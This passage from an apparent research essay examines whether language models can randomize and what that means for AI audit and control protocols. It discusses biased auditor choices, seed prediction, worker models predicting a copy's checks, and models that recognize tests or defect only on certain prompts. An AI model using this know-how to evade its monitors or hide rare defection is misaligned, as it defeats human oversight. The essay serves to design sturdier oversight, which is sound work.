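*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tested whether models recognize that they should randomize, separately from whether they can produce random numbers. In a competitive game modelled on a horse race, the system offered each model a ready-made random move, so the model only had to accept it. Weaker models ignored the offer, and stronger ones accepted it mainly when the prompt told them that choosing evenly was the equilibrium. This is a problem if a safety protocol relies on a model to recognize an adversarial situation by itself, because an opponent won't tell the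 model when to randomize.

The idea of a one-time decision also fits models badly, because an opponent may already have seen other copies answer the same prompt.

Foster therefore recommends that people who know the right probabilities state them in the prompt and supply a randomizer, instead of leaving the strategy to the model. If the model has to choose the strategy, its operators can at least test it before they deploy it, by measuring how often it picks each action. That would reveal a habit like Gemma 4's, but it wouldn't make the model use the randomizer.

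## Do random number tools, seeds and prompts solve the problem?

In Foster's experiments, models followed stated probabilities almost perfectly with a randomizer that returned a fresh number on every request. Many models have only a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can run code they have written. Others have no tools and rely on a number in the prompt, their own arithmetic or a carefully worded request. All of these remedies can bring a model's frequencies closer to the target, but they differ in whether the choices are independent and whether an opponent who knows the method can predict them.

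### Running code

Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code to pick a random digit. The code always correctly called a standard function for random whole numbers. It usually set no seed, in which case Python normally takes a fresh one from the operating system. But separate requests kept returning the same result. The researchers suspect that the sandbox running the code fixed the seed, so every run started from the same state.

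Even a perfect generator is useless if it restarts with the same seed before each draw. If the first number is always 0.64, an auditor that checks a task whenever the number is below 0.1 will never check anything. A tester who drew 1,000 numbers in a single run would miss the fault, because those numbers would look random. The tester has to compare the first numbers from many separate runs.

The problem went away when the prompt told Gemini 3.0 Pro to seed the generator differently on each run, for example with the current time. Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the necessary line of code. Requests made at almost the same moment could also bring back some of the bias.

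However, an opponent may be able to guess a seed taken from the current time. Suppose a program seeds its generator once, from a clock that counts microseconds, and then draws a long schedule with an audit rate of 10%. An opponent who knows the minute the program started has 60 million possible seeds to try. After watching about 60 choices, the opponent can usually rule out every seed but the right one and compute the rest of the schedule. Python's *secrets* module avoids this problem because it gets its numbers from the operating system's secure random source.

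Gu and colleagues suggest giving the model a sampler that keeps its state between requests, so each request continues the sequence instead of restarting it. This gives the right frequencies and independent choices. It also makes the choices unpredictable if the sampler uses a secure generator and the opponent can't read its state.

### A random number in the prompt

Operators can also draw a number themselves and put it in the prompt, so that the model only has to convert it into a choice. In one of Gu's examples, the prompt gave Qwen3-32B a number of about 0.64 and asked it to choose from red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black. The model divided the interval from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, one for each colour in order. It answered purple, the fifth colour, because 0.64 falls in the fifth part, which runs from about 0.57 to 0.71.

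Converting a supplied number into a choice involves no chance, so a model that strongly favours some answers can still do it correctly. Among Qwen3 models, those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters failed a statistical test on the digits 0 to 9, while those with 4 billion or more passed. The four that passed had the same test result to two decimal places, as expected if they had all converted the same supplied numbers correctly. Converting a number into a draw from a bell curve takes harder arithmetic. The model with 4 billion parameters failed at this, but those with 8 billion or more passed.

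With this method, the choices are as independent and unpredictable as the supplied numbers. Gu and colleagues print two of their numbers in full, 0.6394267984578837 and 0.025010755222666936, which are the first two that Python's standard generator produces from the seed 42. Seed 42 is fine for an experiment on frequencies, but an opponent who guessed it or read the prompts could have predicted every choice.

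The instructions should also specify which option goes with which interval. Otherwise the model can assign options to intervals after it has seen the number, which may bring back its original bias.

### Simulating a generator by hand

A model without tools can also run a pseudorandom generator step by step in its written reasoning. Gu and colleagues put a generator's code and a seed in the prompt and compared the model's answers with the generator's real output. For numbers between 0 and 1, they counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.01 of that output.

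| Model | Digits 0 to 9 | Numbers from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 92% |

The models struggled when the target was a bell curve, because the algorithm then needs two random numbers for each draw. By the time a model computed the second, the generator's state had grown so large that the model often multiplied it incorrectly. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write out a long calculation for each choice.

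Each request needs a new seed, which the researchers supplied. When they asked the models to choose their own seeds, the models chose some seeds more often than others and the bias returned. For example, if a model using the toy generator described earlier nearly always picked 7 as its seed, the first output would nearly always be 6.

Supplying a seed corrects the frequencies of a model's outputs, but the seed may not be secret. In the experiment, a seed could be the request's position in the series plus a constant, so anyone who knew the constant could compute the seed.

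Generators simple enough to run by hand can also be predictable to an opponent who doesn't know the seed. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on many sequences from generators that multiply, add and keep a remainder, like the toy one. The networks could then predict sequences from generators whose multiplier, added constant and divisor they had never seen. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* extends this to generators that also scramble their output, including cases that no published classical attack could solve. Those generators had at most about four million possible states, far fewer than generators in ordinary software have.

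### A random string as a seed

Kou Misaki and Takuya Akiba of the Japanese company Sakana AI got much better frequencies from a prompt alone. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), they told models to write a random string and then use it to make the choice, but left the conversion method to the model.

The models usually relied on one of two methods. The simpler one adds up the characters' numerical codes and takes the remainder after division by a fixed number. Suppose a coin should land heads 30% of the time and the model writes "k7Qz". The standard codes are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 5. If remainders of 0, 1 and 2 mean heads, the answer is tails. The other method, a rolling hash, multiplies each code by a different power of a fixed number before adding, so the order of the characters also affects the result. DeepSeek-R1 often used it when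 the target probabilities were unequal.

Adding many characters works because small biases largely cancel out. Suppose each character independently has a 60% chance of having an odd code. The chance that the total is odd is 60% for one character, 48% for two, 50.4% for three and 49.92% for four. More generally, let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the remainder of character i and an even spread over m remainders. Misaki and Akiba prove that, for a prime number m and independent characters, the distance of the final result from an even spread is at most

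(√(m − 1)/2) × (2d₁) × (2d₂) × ... × (2dₙ)

This shrinks quickly as the string gets longer, as long as most of the distances are well below one half.

The characters have to vary independently, though. When Irregular asked Claude for passwords, one string came up in 36% of the answers. If a model used strings like these to flip a coin, and its other strings split evenly between heads and tails, the coin would land on the most common string's side 68% of the time, however long the strings were. Misaki and Akiba also prove a result for characters that depend on each other, but it requires every character to keep some minimum probability whatever came before it.

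In practice, the improvement was large. The researchers compared the models' choices with the target using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The table shows the divergence multiplied by 1,000, first for a coin that should land heads 30% of the time and then for a choice among nine options, one with a probability of 36% and the others 8% each.

| Model | Coin, without → with string | Nine options, without → with string |
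|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111 → 4 | 297 → 45 |
| GPT-4o | 117 → 10 | 290 → 34 |
| o4-mini | 86 → 13 | 62 → 19 |
| QwQ-32B | 110 → 2 | 261 → 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 → 2 | 138 → 18 |
| Pseudorandom generator | 2 | 14 |

Without the string, GPT-4o scored 117 on the coin, exactly what a model gets by answering tails every time, so its response was a pure step. With the string, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length, came close to the generator. GPT-4o's score of 10 still corresponds to an error of roughly 13 percentage points in 100 flips, compared with about 6 for the generator. A 13-point error would be too large for an audit rate of 10%.

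Rewording the prompt didn't work as well. Using 50 paraphrases of the request, with the options in random order, did well when all the options were supposed to be equally likely, but worse when they weren't. Shuffling the options removes a preference for a position in the list, but it doesn't make a model choose the less likely option as often as it should.

The string method has sometimes failed. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often converted the string incorrectly. QwQ-32B sometimes used only the first character of its string, which tended to be the same digit each time.

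### When the model makes its own seed

Misaki and Akiba also had a model play rock-paper-scissors against ten strong bots that looked for patterns. With the string method, its average score over matches of 100 rounds was close to zero, as it would be for a player who chose each move with probability one third. It did worse when the prompt only told it to choose randomly.

This test is weaker than it sounds. The bots saw the full history of the match, but the model didn't, so its moves couldn't depend on earlier ones and the bots could exploit only uneven frequencies. The bots also had no copy of the model and couldn't read the strings.

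An opponent with a copy of the model and the prompt gains little if the software draws each character of the string at random and the resulting choices match the target distribution. But if the string appears in a log or a shared conversation, the opponent can repeat the calculation and learn the model's choice.

At a temperature of zero, a copy of the model with the same prompt would normally write the same string. Misaki and Akiba generated strings at this setting and found that longer reasoning made them more complex and harder to compress. They call such strings high-entropy, but Turan and colleagues define entropy relative to what an observer knows, and an observer who can run the same model with the same prompt has almost no uncertainty about the string.

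The risk is greater when one string determines many choices. Suppose a model invents a seed and a good generator uses it to draw a month of inspections. The schedule will have the right frequencies and pass tests for independence, but an opponent who guesses the seed can compute the entire schedule. If the model's seeds were as repetitive as Claude's passwords, the opponent's first guess would be right about a third of the time. Irregular estimates that those passwords have 27 bits of entropy. If the seeds had the same entropy and were all equally likely, there would be about 130 million of them, and an ordinary computer could test them all against the first few dozen inspections.

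According to Gizmodo, Irregular called the weakness of such passwords "unfixable by prompting or temperature adjustments". The string method's success doesn't contradict this, because a coin flip needs only one bit of entropy, which even a mediocre string can supply. A secret seed needs about 128 bits, and a generator can't add entropy that the seed lacks.

### Accepting or rejecting a proposal

Another prompting method adapts rejection sampling, a standard way of turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) used ordinary software to propose a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. They gave the model the target distribution, the proposal distribution and the proposed value, and asked it whether to accept the value. After a rejection, the software proposed a new value and the model decided again.

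If the target probability of a 1 is p, and p is below one half, the model should accept every 0 and accept a 1 with probability

p/(1 − p)

For an audit rate of 10%, where 1 means "check", the model should accept every proposed skip and one in nine proposed checks. Out of 18 proposals, it would accept nine skips and one check on average, so one accepted value in ten would be a check.

The researchers tested 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 70B's average error was about 20 percentage points when it answered directly and about 6 with rejection sampling. A perfect sampler would have averaged about 3 with the same number of answers. Rejection sampling also reduced the error for the other three models, in most cases by more than half.

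The outside software now provides part of the randomness, though the model still has to make a random choice when it decides whether to accept a 1. Even if a model had a pure step response, and so accepted a 1 only if it should do so more than half the time, its average error would fall from 25 to about 14 percentage points. At an audit rate of 10%, though, it would reject every proposed check and never inspect anything.

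Part of the improvement came from Llama often miscalculating the acceptance probability. When the researchers removed the outside randomness by always proposing a 1, Llama's average error was about 12 points, still lower than when it answered directly. When the prompt helped it calculate the probability correctly, the error rose to 18 points, which makes the method hard to rely on.

Xiao and colleagues reasonably argue that models need some way to randomize where they can't use tools, and that the experiment helps explain how models handle probability. But operators who can supply a fair coin flip with each prompt could also supply a random number, which leaves less for the model to get wrong. Each decision uses a separate conversation, so the choices should be independent if the proposals are. The proposals must also stay secret, because a model that follows the method accepts every proposed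 skip.

### Asking for a list with probabilities

*Verbalized sampling* was designed to make answers such as jokes and stories more varied. The prompt asks for several possible answers, usually five, and a probability for each. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) also tested it on a six-sided die, with 600 rolls for each method. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a fair die and averaged it across models.

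| Prompt | Divergence from a fair die |
|---|---|
| One roll | 0.926 |
| Reason, then one roll | 1.163 |
| Several rolls in a list | 0.058 |
| Several rolls with probabilities | 0.027 |

A fair die would score well under 0.01 with this many rolls. The method therefore gets the frequencies roughly right, but much of the improvement comes from asking for a list, which lets the model balance its answers. The score doesn't measure whether the five rolls in a reply are independent. Five independent rolls are all different only about 9% of the time. If a model always listed five different faces, an opponent who had seen four would have only two candidates for the fifth.

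The stated probabilities may also follow the wrong distribution. When Zhang and colleagues asked for US states, the probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. They may help recover what a model learned before post-training, but they don't give each of the 50 states an equal chance. Verbalized sampling's benefit for variety is also disputed. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), it did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse.

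When only the model can estimate the target probabilities, it can write them down and let software make the draw, which reduced the error to 0.03 in Jang's experiments. The model doesn't have to state the probabilities if operators know them.

### Training a model to use randomness

Ordinary training rewards good average performance, which randomizing does not improve. In *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*, von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) instead trained small networks to do well on their worst cases and gave each network a random seed as part of its input.

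In one memory test, suppose a network reads 20 items but can store only ten, and an opponent then asks for one of them. If the network always stores the first ten, the opponent can ask for the eleventh and win every time. If the seed determines which ten it stores, the network has a 50% chance of having stored whichever item the opponent requests. The researchers assume the opponent knows the network's algorithm but not the seed's value, and a random audit has to withstand the same kind of opponent.

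To give the worst cases more weight, they averaged the network's loss on each question over several seeds, raised that average to a power q, averaged the results across questions and took the q-th root. With two questions, a fixed strategy might have losses of 0 and 1, while a random one has an expected loss of 0.5 on both. Both strategies score 0.5 when q is 1, but when q is 2 the fixed strategy scores 0.71 and the random one still scores 0.5, so training favours the random one.

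Networks trained with q equal to 1 did not use the seed. Those trained with large values of q, such as 100, learned to use it and did much better on difficult inputs. The same approach worked for colouring the points on a ring and for exploring a small grid. But these were small networks trained for single tasks, and the computation required grows with the number of seeds tried for each example. The networks also relied on randomness supplied from outside and did not learn to produce it.

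More recent training methods for language models mostly aim for variety. Gu and colleagues cite two from 2024, one of which trains a model to match a chosen distribution. They consider it unclear whether developers could add these methods to general post-training without weakening the methods' effect or the model's other abilities. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two methods from 2025 that change the training examples. Spectrum Tuning uses many different valid answers, and DivPO keeps good answers that are rare. *PRISM* (2026) trains models to vary their answers on demand, and the models kept this variety through later reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems.

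*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of the base model's layers in the post-trained network. In three model families, this made answers to open-ended questions more varied while keeping most of them correct. But a model can give many different answers and still choose one of them far too often. Base models are poor samplers too, so recovering their variety wouldn't be enough to produce an audit rate of 10%.

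## Can a language model decide which work to audit?

The earlier example of a security agent that inspects one of four servers comes from an experiment by Gu and colleagues. They had three Gemini models choose among servers A, B, C and D, with 1,024 separate requests per model. In the prompt, they told the models to give every server the same probability and explained that this would stop an attacker from exploiting the models' habits.

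Gemini 3.1 Pro chose C in 70% of requests, B in 29.7%, A in 0.2% and D in 0.1%, so it inspected D about once in the whole experiment. The researchers then calculated how often an attacker who knew these frequencies would succeed by always targeting the least-inspected server.

| Auditor | Inspects its least-watched server | Attack succeeds | Average successes before the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
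| Even choice | 25% | 75% | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 96.6% | about 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1% | 99.9% | about 1,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.1% | 99.9% | about 1,000 |

The last column is a rough estimate for the two weakest auditors, because it depends on about one inspection in 1,024. The true rate could be as high as 0.5%, which would let an attacker get away with about 180 attacks on average. Choosing the least-inspected server after seeing the results also exaggerates the bias slightly, but a perfectly even auditor would have scored only about 77% in the same test.

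The models didn't have to work out the right strategy, since the prompt supplied it. They only had to follow it.

### A 10% audit rate that becomes zero

The patrol agent at least inspects something on every request, but a reviewer with a step response checks nothing when it is supposed to audit 10% of the work. *Do Language Models Mix?* tested a 10% probability, and the table shows how often each model chose the letter it was supposed to choose 10% of the time. Foster tested only three of the models without reasoning.

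| Model | After reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | not tested |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | not tested |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 | 0% | 12% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 2% | 65% |

If that letter had meant "check this task", five of the six models would have audited nothing after reasoning. Nemotron would have audited 2% of tasks, which is hardly better. In the inspection game described earlier, the worker earns an average of 0.8 by cheating when 2% of tasks are audited, and 1 when none are.

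Without reasoning, Qwen3.8 barely responds to the target percentage in its instructions. It chose the less likely letter 18% of the time when the target was 1%, and 21% when the target was 25%. An operator who tested it only at 10% would approve it because its rate there looks almost right by coincidence.

Auditing differs from choosing letters because a model that reads real work may check more of it when something looks suspicious. That could be useful, but it wouldn't ensure that unsuspicious work is audited 10% of the time.

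The models' written reasoning can also mislead readers of the audit log. A keyword search found that 88% of Nemotron's replies and 68% of Qwen3.8's included a statement that the model couldn't produce a random outcome. Yet 82% of Nemotron's replies also described the result of an imagined draw. If a reviewing model writes that it rolled 62 out of 100 and therefore skipped a task, a supervisor can't tell from the text whether it made a draw at all.

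Some systems already leave random sampling to an agent. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a group of agents that find and summarize studies of how people work with AI. At each of three steps, an audit agent draws its own random sample of 30 papers and repeats the other agents' work. It agreed with the screening agent on 27 of 30 decisions (90%). If software drew the sample, this result suggests that the two agents would agree on between 73% and 98% of all papers. If the agent picked the papers itself, that range doesn't apply, because its choices may be easier or harder to screen than the rest. Nobody is trying to evade this audit, so the worst outcome is a misleading estimate.

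### When the auditor and the worker are copies

A worker that runs on the same model as the auditor can predict what the auditor will check by considering what it would check in the auditor's place, without studying the auditor's past choices.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often copies of a model make the same choice. The study gave 16 models 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour, and compared their answers with those of 301 people. Two copies of a model gave the same answer 58% of the time on average, compared with 14% for two people. When the instructions rewarded only different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time and people 4%.

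Shared habits can help the auditor catch careless mistakes. If a worker makes its mistakes in the first file that comes to mind, and the auditor opens that file for the same reason, the auditor will find more mistakes than it would by choosing at random. Shared habits become dangerous when the worker deliberately avoids what its copy would check. The drop from 58% to 27% suggests that models can partly do this. DeepSeek-R1's copies went from matching 65% of the time to 11%, although Gemma 3's stayed above 90%. Both copies were trying to differ in this experiment, and an auditor that isn't trying to be unpredictable would probably be easier to avoid.

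Using a different model as the auditor reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Different models matched 36% of the time when they had no reason to match or differ, still more than twice the rate for people.

Copies may also overlook the same faults once the auditor opens the right file. Suppose the worker and the auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. Both miss it with probability

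p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the worker and the auditor each miss 10% of faults, both miss the same fault 1% of the time when their misses are independent and 10% of the time when they are perfectly correlated, in which case the auditor adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, derive a correlation of about 0.44 from earlier work in which nine AI judges were worth roughly two independent ones. At that correlation, about 5% of faults would escape both, so the auditor would catch only half of what the worker missed. They caution that the judges were scoring text, not auditing, so the estimate may not apply to auditors.

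This matters for the audit rate because deterrence depends on the chance of being caught, which is the audit rate multiplied by the chance that an audit detects the violation. If a copy detects only half of all violations, auditing 20% of tasks deters no more than auditing 10% with a reviewer that detects all of them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the overlap between models may be getting worse. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that combining models from different families made their errors less correlated but did not reduce their shared blind spot. A random draw made outside the models stops the worker from predicting which files the auditor will open, but it doesn't help catch faults that both models overlook. Those faults call for a different kind of reviewer,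 such as a person or a conventional program that tests the work.

### How much work do people check?

AI companies now rely heavily on models to review other models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, estimates that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the leading companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of these, after other AI systems have filtered and summarized them. These figures imply that at least 50 million transcripts a week go unflagged and cannot reach a person this way.

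A natural addition is to have someone check a random share of all the work, flagged or not. If people read another 50 transcripts a week, drawn from the full set, each transcript would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of selection. That wouldn't deter anything, but it would reveal common problems. If a fault appears in a fraction f of transcripts, the chance that n random draws include at least one example is

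1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A weekly sample of 50 transcripts has a 92% chance of including a fault that appears in 5% of transcripts. For a fault that appears in 0.1% of transcripts, the chance is 5% in one week but 93% over a year.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses the same formula to plan a different kind of audit, in which auditors would question the people responsible for AI-assisted research to find out whether they understand it. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose some projects because they show warning signs, and others at random or from each part of the organization.

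Under their proposal, auditors may drop a project they chose for its warning signs if a closer look reassures them. But they must audit any project selected at random, because if they could discard random selections, they would soon be choosing the sample themselves.

Random checks frequent enough to deter misconduct would cover far more work than people can read. Models will probably have to do most of that reading, but they don't have to choose which work to check.

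### Dice, beacons and hashes

In a sound design, a person or a published rule sets the audit rate and specifies which work it covers. The worker submits a task, and the system stores a copy that the worker can't change. Once the copy is stored, ordinary code running outside both models decides whether to audit the task.

Election officials in several US states follow this order in public. After an election, they draw a random sample of ballots and check them by hand against the reported result. Colorado gets the seed for the draw by rolling 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*. Georgia had 20 participants each roll a die, according to the Georgia Recorder. The *Random Seed* section of the California Code of Regulations requires officials to announce the meeting at least five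 days ahead and to choose members of the public at random to take turns rolling.

Twenty ten-sided dice can produce 10²⁰ different seeds, which is about 66 bits of entropy. That is enough for an audit seed, which only has to be unpredictable until the dice land, though it would be too little for a secret that has to last for years. The votes are already in by then, so officials can publish the seed. Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* gives one such seed, 92657835917072365834, and names the program that turned it into a sample. Anyone with the seed, the program and the list of ballots can repeat the draw and get the same sample. *Randomness Beacon Applications* (Brandão, 2021) points out that a public audit needs an exact procedure for using the random numbers as well as the numbers themselves.

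Rolling dice would be too slow for an auditor that handles thousands of tasks a day, but such an auditor could use a *randomness beacon*, a public service that releases fresh random numbers at regular intervals. In NIST's proposed format, each release contains 512 new random bits, a time stamp and a digital signature. The releases are linked in a chain, which makes it hard to alter an old one unnoticed. NIST's *Usages of Public Randomness* (2019) suggests using beacons to select officials for financial audits and to keep bias out of random security checks.

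A beacon's numbers are public, so the worker can see them, and someone inside the service might see them early. A secret seed avoids both problems, but the auditor's operators could try many seeds and keep one that leaves a favoured task unaudited. Combining the beacon with a secret seed prevents this, provided the operators commit to the seed before the beacon's numbers are released.

They can commit with a cryptographic *hash*, a fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data. Computing the fingerprint is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one, or to recover a long random input from its fingerprint. The procedure could work like this:

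1. Before the work starts, software generates a random 256-bit seed, s, and publishes its hash.
2. The worker submits task number i, and the system records a hash of the submission.
3. The beacon releases its next random number, b.
4. Code outside the models hashes s, b and i together and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.1, the task gets an audit.
5. At the end of the month, the operators publish s. Anyone can check it against the hash from the first step and repeat every draw.

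The worker can't predict the draws without s. The operators can't choose s to get the draws they want, because they commit to it before b exists, and the people who run the beacon can't choose b to get the draws they want without knowing s. Until the operators publish s at the end of the month, they have to keep it where neither the worker nor the auditing model can read it. If they don't publish it then, outsiders should treat the whole month's draws as unverified.

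A method like the one in *Verifiable Random Selection* (Thomson, 2023) would better suit reviewers who can handle only a fixed number of tasks, because it produces a sample of exactly the right size. Whoever runs the draw first publishes the list of options and names a future source of randomness. Once the random numbers are available, they compute a number for each option, sort the list by those numbers and select from the top. The method is safe for audits as long as the worker has submitted the whole batch before the draw.

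### What the model can still do

A model can read the selected work and report what it finds. It can also estimate which tasks look risky, provided its estimates can only add audits to those the random draw selects. Let p₀ be the minimum audit rate and aᵢ a number between 0 and 1 based on the model's risk score for task i. Code could then audit the task with probability

pᵢ = p₀ + (1 − p₀)aᵢ

With a minimum of 10%, a task with the lowest score has a 10% chance of an audit, and a task with the highest score always gets one. A biased score can waste the reviewers' time, but every task could still be audited. The operators have to reserve enough capacity for the random audits first, or too many high-scoring tasks could use it up.

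The random audits also show what the score misses. Suppose 40 tasks get the highest score, and audits find violations in 12 of them. The other 960 tasks get the minimum rate of 10%, and audits find two violations there. Each of those two stands for about ten, so the estimated total is

12 + 2/0.1 = 32

The score would then have missed about 20 of the 32 violations. Only two were found at random, so the number missed could be from 2 to about 70, and the operators would want several months of results before changing the score.

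Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI systems gather evidence for an audit but not issue its conclusion. Under their protocol, a named person signs the conclusion and has the authority to withhold it.

### Do the audits match the rule?

If the operators publish the seed, the best test is to repeat every draw and compare the results with the log. Even one mismatch needs an explanation. It is just as important to check that every selected task has a finished audit and that the list of tasks in the draw matches the list of tasks the worker completed, since a task missing from the draw has no chance of being audited.

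A correct hash doesn't prove that a record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification service that excluded 74 web addresses from its results because its software had stopped reading each one at 8,388,608 bytes. The hash of a record cut off this way would be valid but would cover only the beginning of the page. They recommend that each record state whether the software finished reading, which set of items the record came from, and what it left out and why.

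If nobody can repeat the draws, an outsider has to rely on statistics. At an audit rate of 10%, 1,000 tasks should usually get between 81 and 119 audits. A model that never audits is easy to catch, because independent 10% draws would skip all of the first 44 tasks only 1% of the time. A model that fills a quota by auditing one task in every block of ten gets the total right, so the outsider has to count how often two neighbouring tasks are both audited. In 1,000 tasks, this would happen about ten times with independent draws and about once with the quota. The outsider should also compare audit rates across workers, file types and positions in the list, where a model's biases are likely to show up.

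### Choices that nobody planned

If code randomly selects which tasks to audit, I think a model's inability to randomize is irrelevant to that decision. An operator who knows the audit rate has no good reason to let a model make the selection.

However, an audit involves many smaller choices. Once the code has selected a long program for review, the model may have to decide which functions to read closely, which inputs to test and which of 40 log files to open. Nobody provides a draw for these, and often nobody knows in advance that they will come up. The chance that a given part of the work gets inspected is

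P(task selected) × P(model examines that part, given that the task is selected)

Suppose the draw selects 10% of tasks, and the model then chooses one of four parts of each selected task to examine. If it chose as unevenly as Gemini 3.1 Pro chose servers, the least-chosen part would have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of inspection, even though the log would show a 10% audit rate.

Operators can shrink this gap by having the code make more of the selections at random. It could select particular functions or log files as well as tasks, or generate the test inputs itself. For choices they can't foresee, operators can give the model a randomizer, with instructions to use it whenever the model examines only part of something. This depends on the model noticing that it is making such a choice, and some models in Foster's game mostly ignored the randomizer when they had to recognize the need themselves.

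Many of the remaining choices are harmless because nobody gains by predicting them. An auditor can safely open the longest log file first every time if it then reads the others. But if the auditor has time to read only one file, a worker that knows this habit can keep evidence of misbehavior out of the longest one.

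## Can a safety argument rest on models being bad at randomizing?

A model that can't randomize makes a poor auditor, but the same weakness looks reassuring in a model that might misbehave. If a model could only defect often or never, a modest number of tests before release would show which. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A model that meant to misbehave and still pass its tests would have to defect rarely.
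2. Defecting rarely requires randomizing.
3. Models can't randomize.
4. So testing would catch any model that misbehaves on purpose.

The argument is appealing partly because the model's mistakes help its overseers whether it defects too rarely or too often. Suppose a model aims to defect on one task in 10,000. If it ends up at zero, as a model with a step response would, it does no harm. If it ends up at 2%, then 200 tests have a 98% chance of exposing it. The argument weakens if the model can get close to its target rate, or if it doesn't need to hit a rate at all.

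### How many tests does it take?

The formula for random audits also applies to tests. If a model defects with probability p on each task, independently of the others, m tests have a 1 − (1 − p)^m chance of including at least one defection.

| Defection rate | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 30,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
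| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

A model that defects on one task in 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, then would defect about 100 times in its first million real tasks. Popular models handle far more than a million tasks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produces one harmful answer a day on average.

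Testers usually face the reverse question of how common defection could still be after n tests without one. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for the defection rate p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of operations. After 1,000 clean tests, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the defection rate is below 0.3%, which still allows almost 3,000 defections a day if the model performs a million tasks daily.

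The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Drug regulators use it to assign a frequency to some side effects that are found only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

The limit also assumes that the testers notice every defection. When researchers report that a treatment had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked. If a grader notices only half of a model's defections, the limit doubles to 6/n.

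### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell tests from real work doesn't need to defect rarely and at random to avoid detection. It could behave well in every test and badly afterwards. This is realistic, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly labelled traditional test cases as tests almost every time.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the older model's reply and has the new model write its own. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations, so it apparently couldn't tell them apart.

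The replays also give decent estimates of how often a model will misbehave. For 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, though some were off by much more. But the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. A million replays would have only a 9.5% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

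### Rare overall but certain on some prompts

Rare defection doesn't require randomizing either. A model that always misbehaves on a particular kind of input will misbehave rarely if that kind of input is rare. In a harmless example from Foster's experiments, models that nearly always picked the first option listed seemed to mix evenly because the order varied between prompts.

The difference matters when an evaluator decides how to spend a testing budget. Suppose one model misbehaves by chance on one run in 1,000, whatever the prompt, and another misbehaves every time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. Both have the same overall rate. The table shows the chance of catching each with 10,000 runs.

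| How the evaluator uses 10,000 runs | Misbehaves by chance | Misbehaves on certain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts, once each | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 prompts, 100 times each | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| One prompt, 10,000 times | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

Varying the prompts works against both models, while repeating a few prompts works against only one of them. The same holds for estimates of the rate. If an evaluator draws n prompts at random and runs each one K times, and the model misbehaves on prompt i with probability pᵢ, the variance of the estimated rate is

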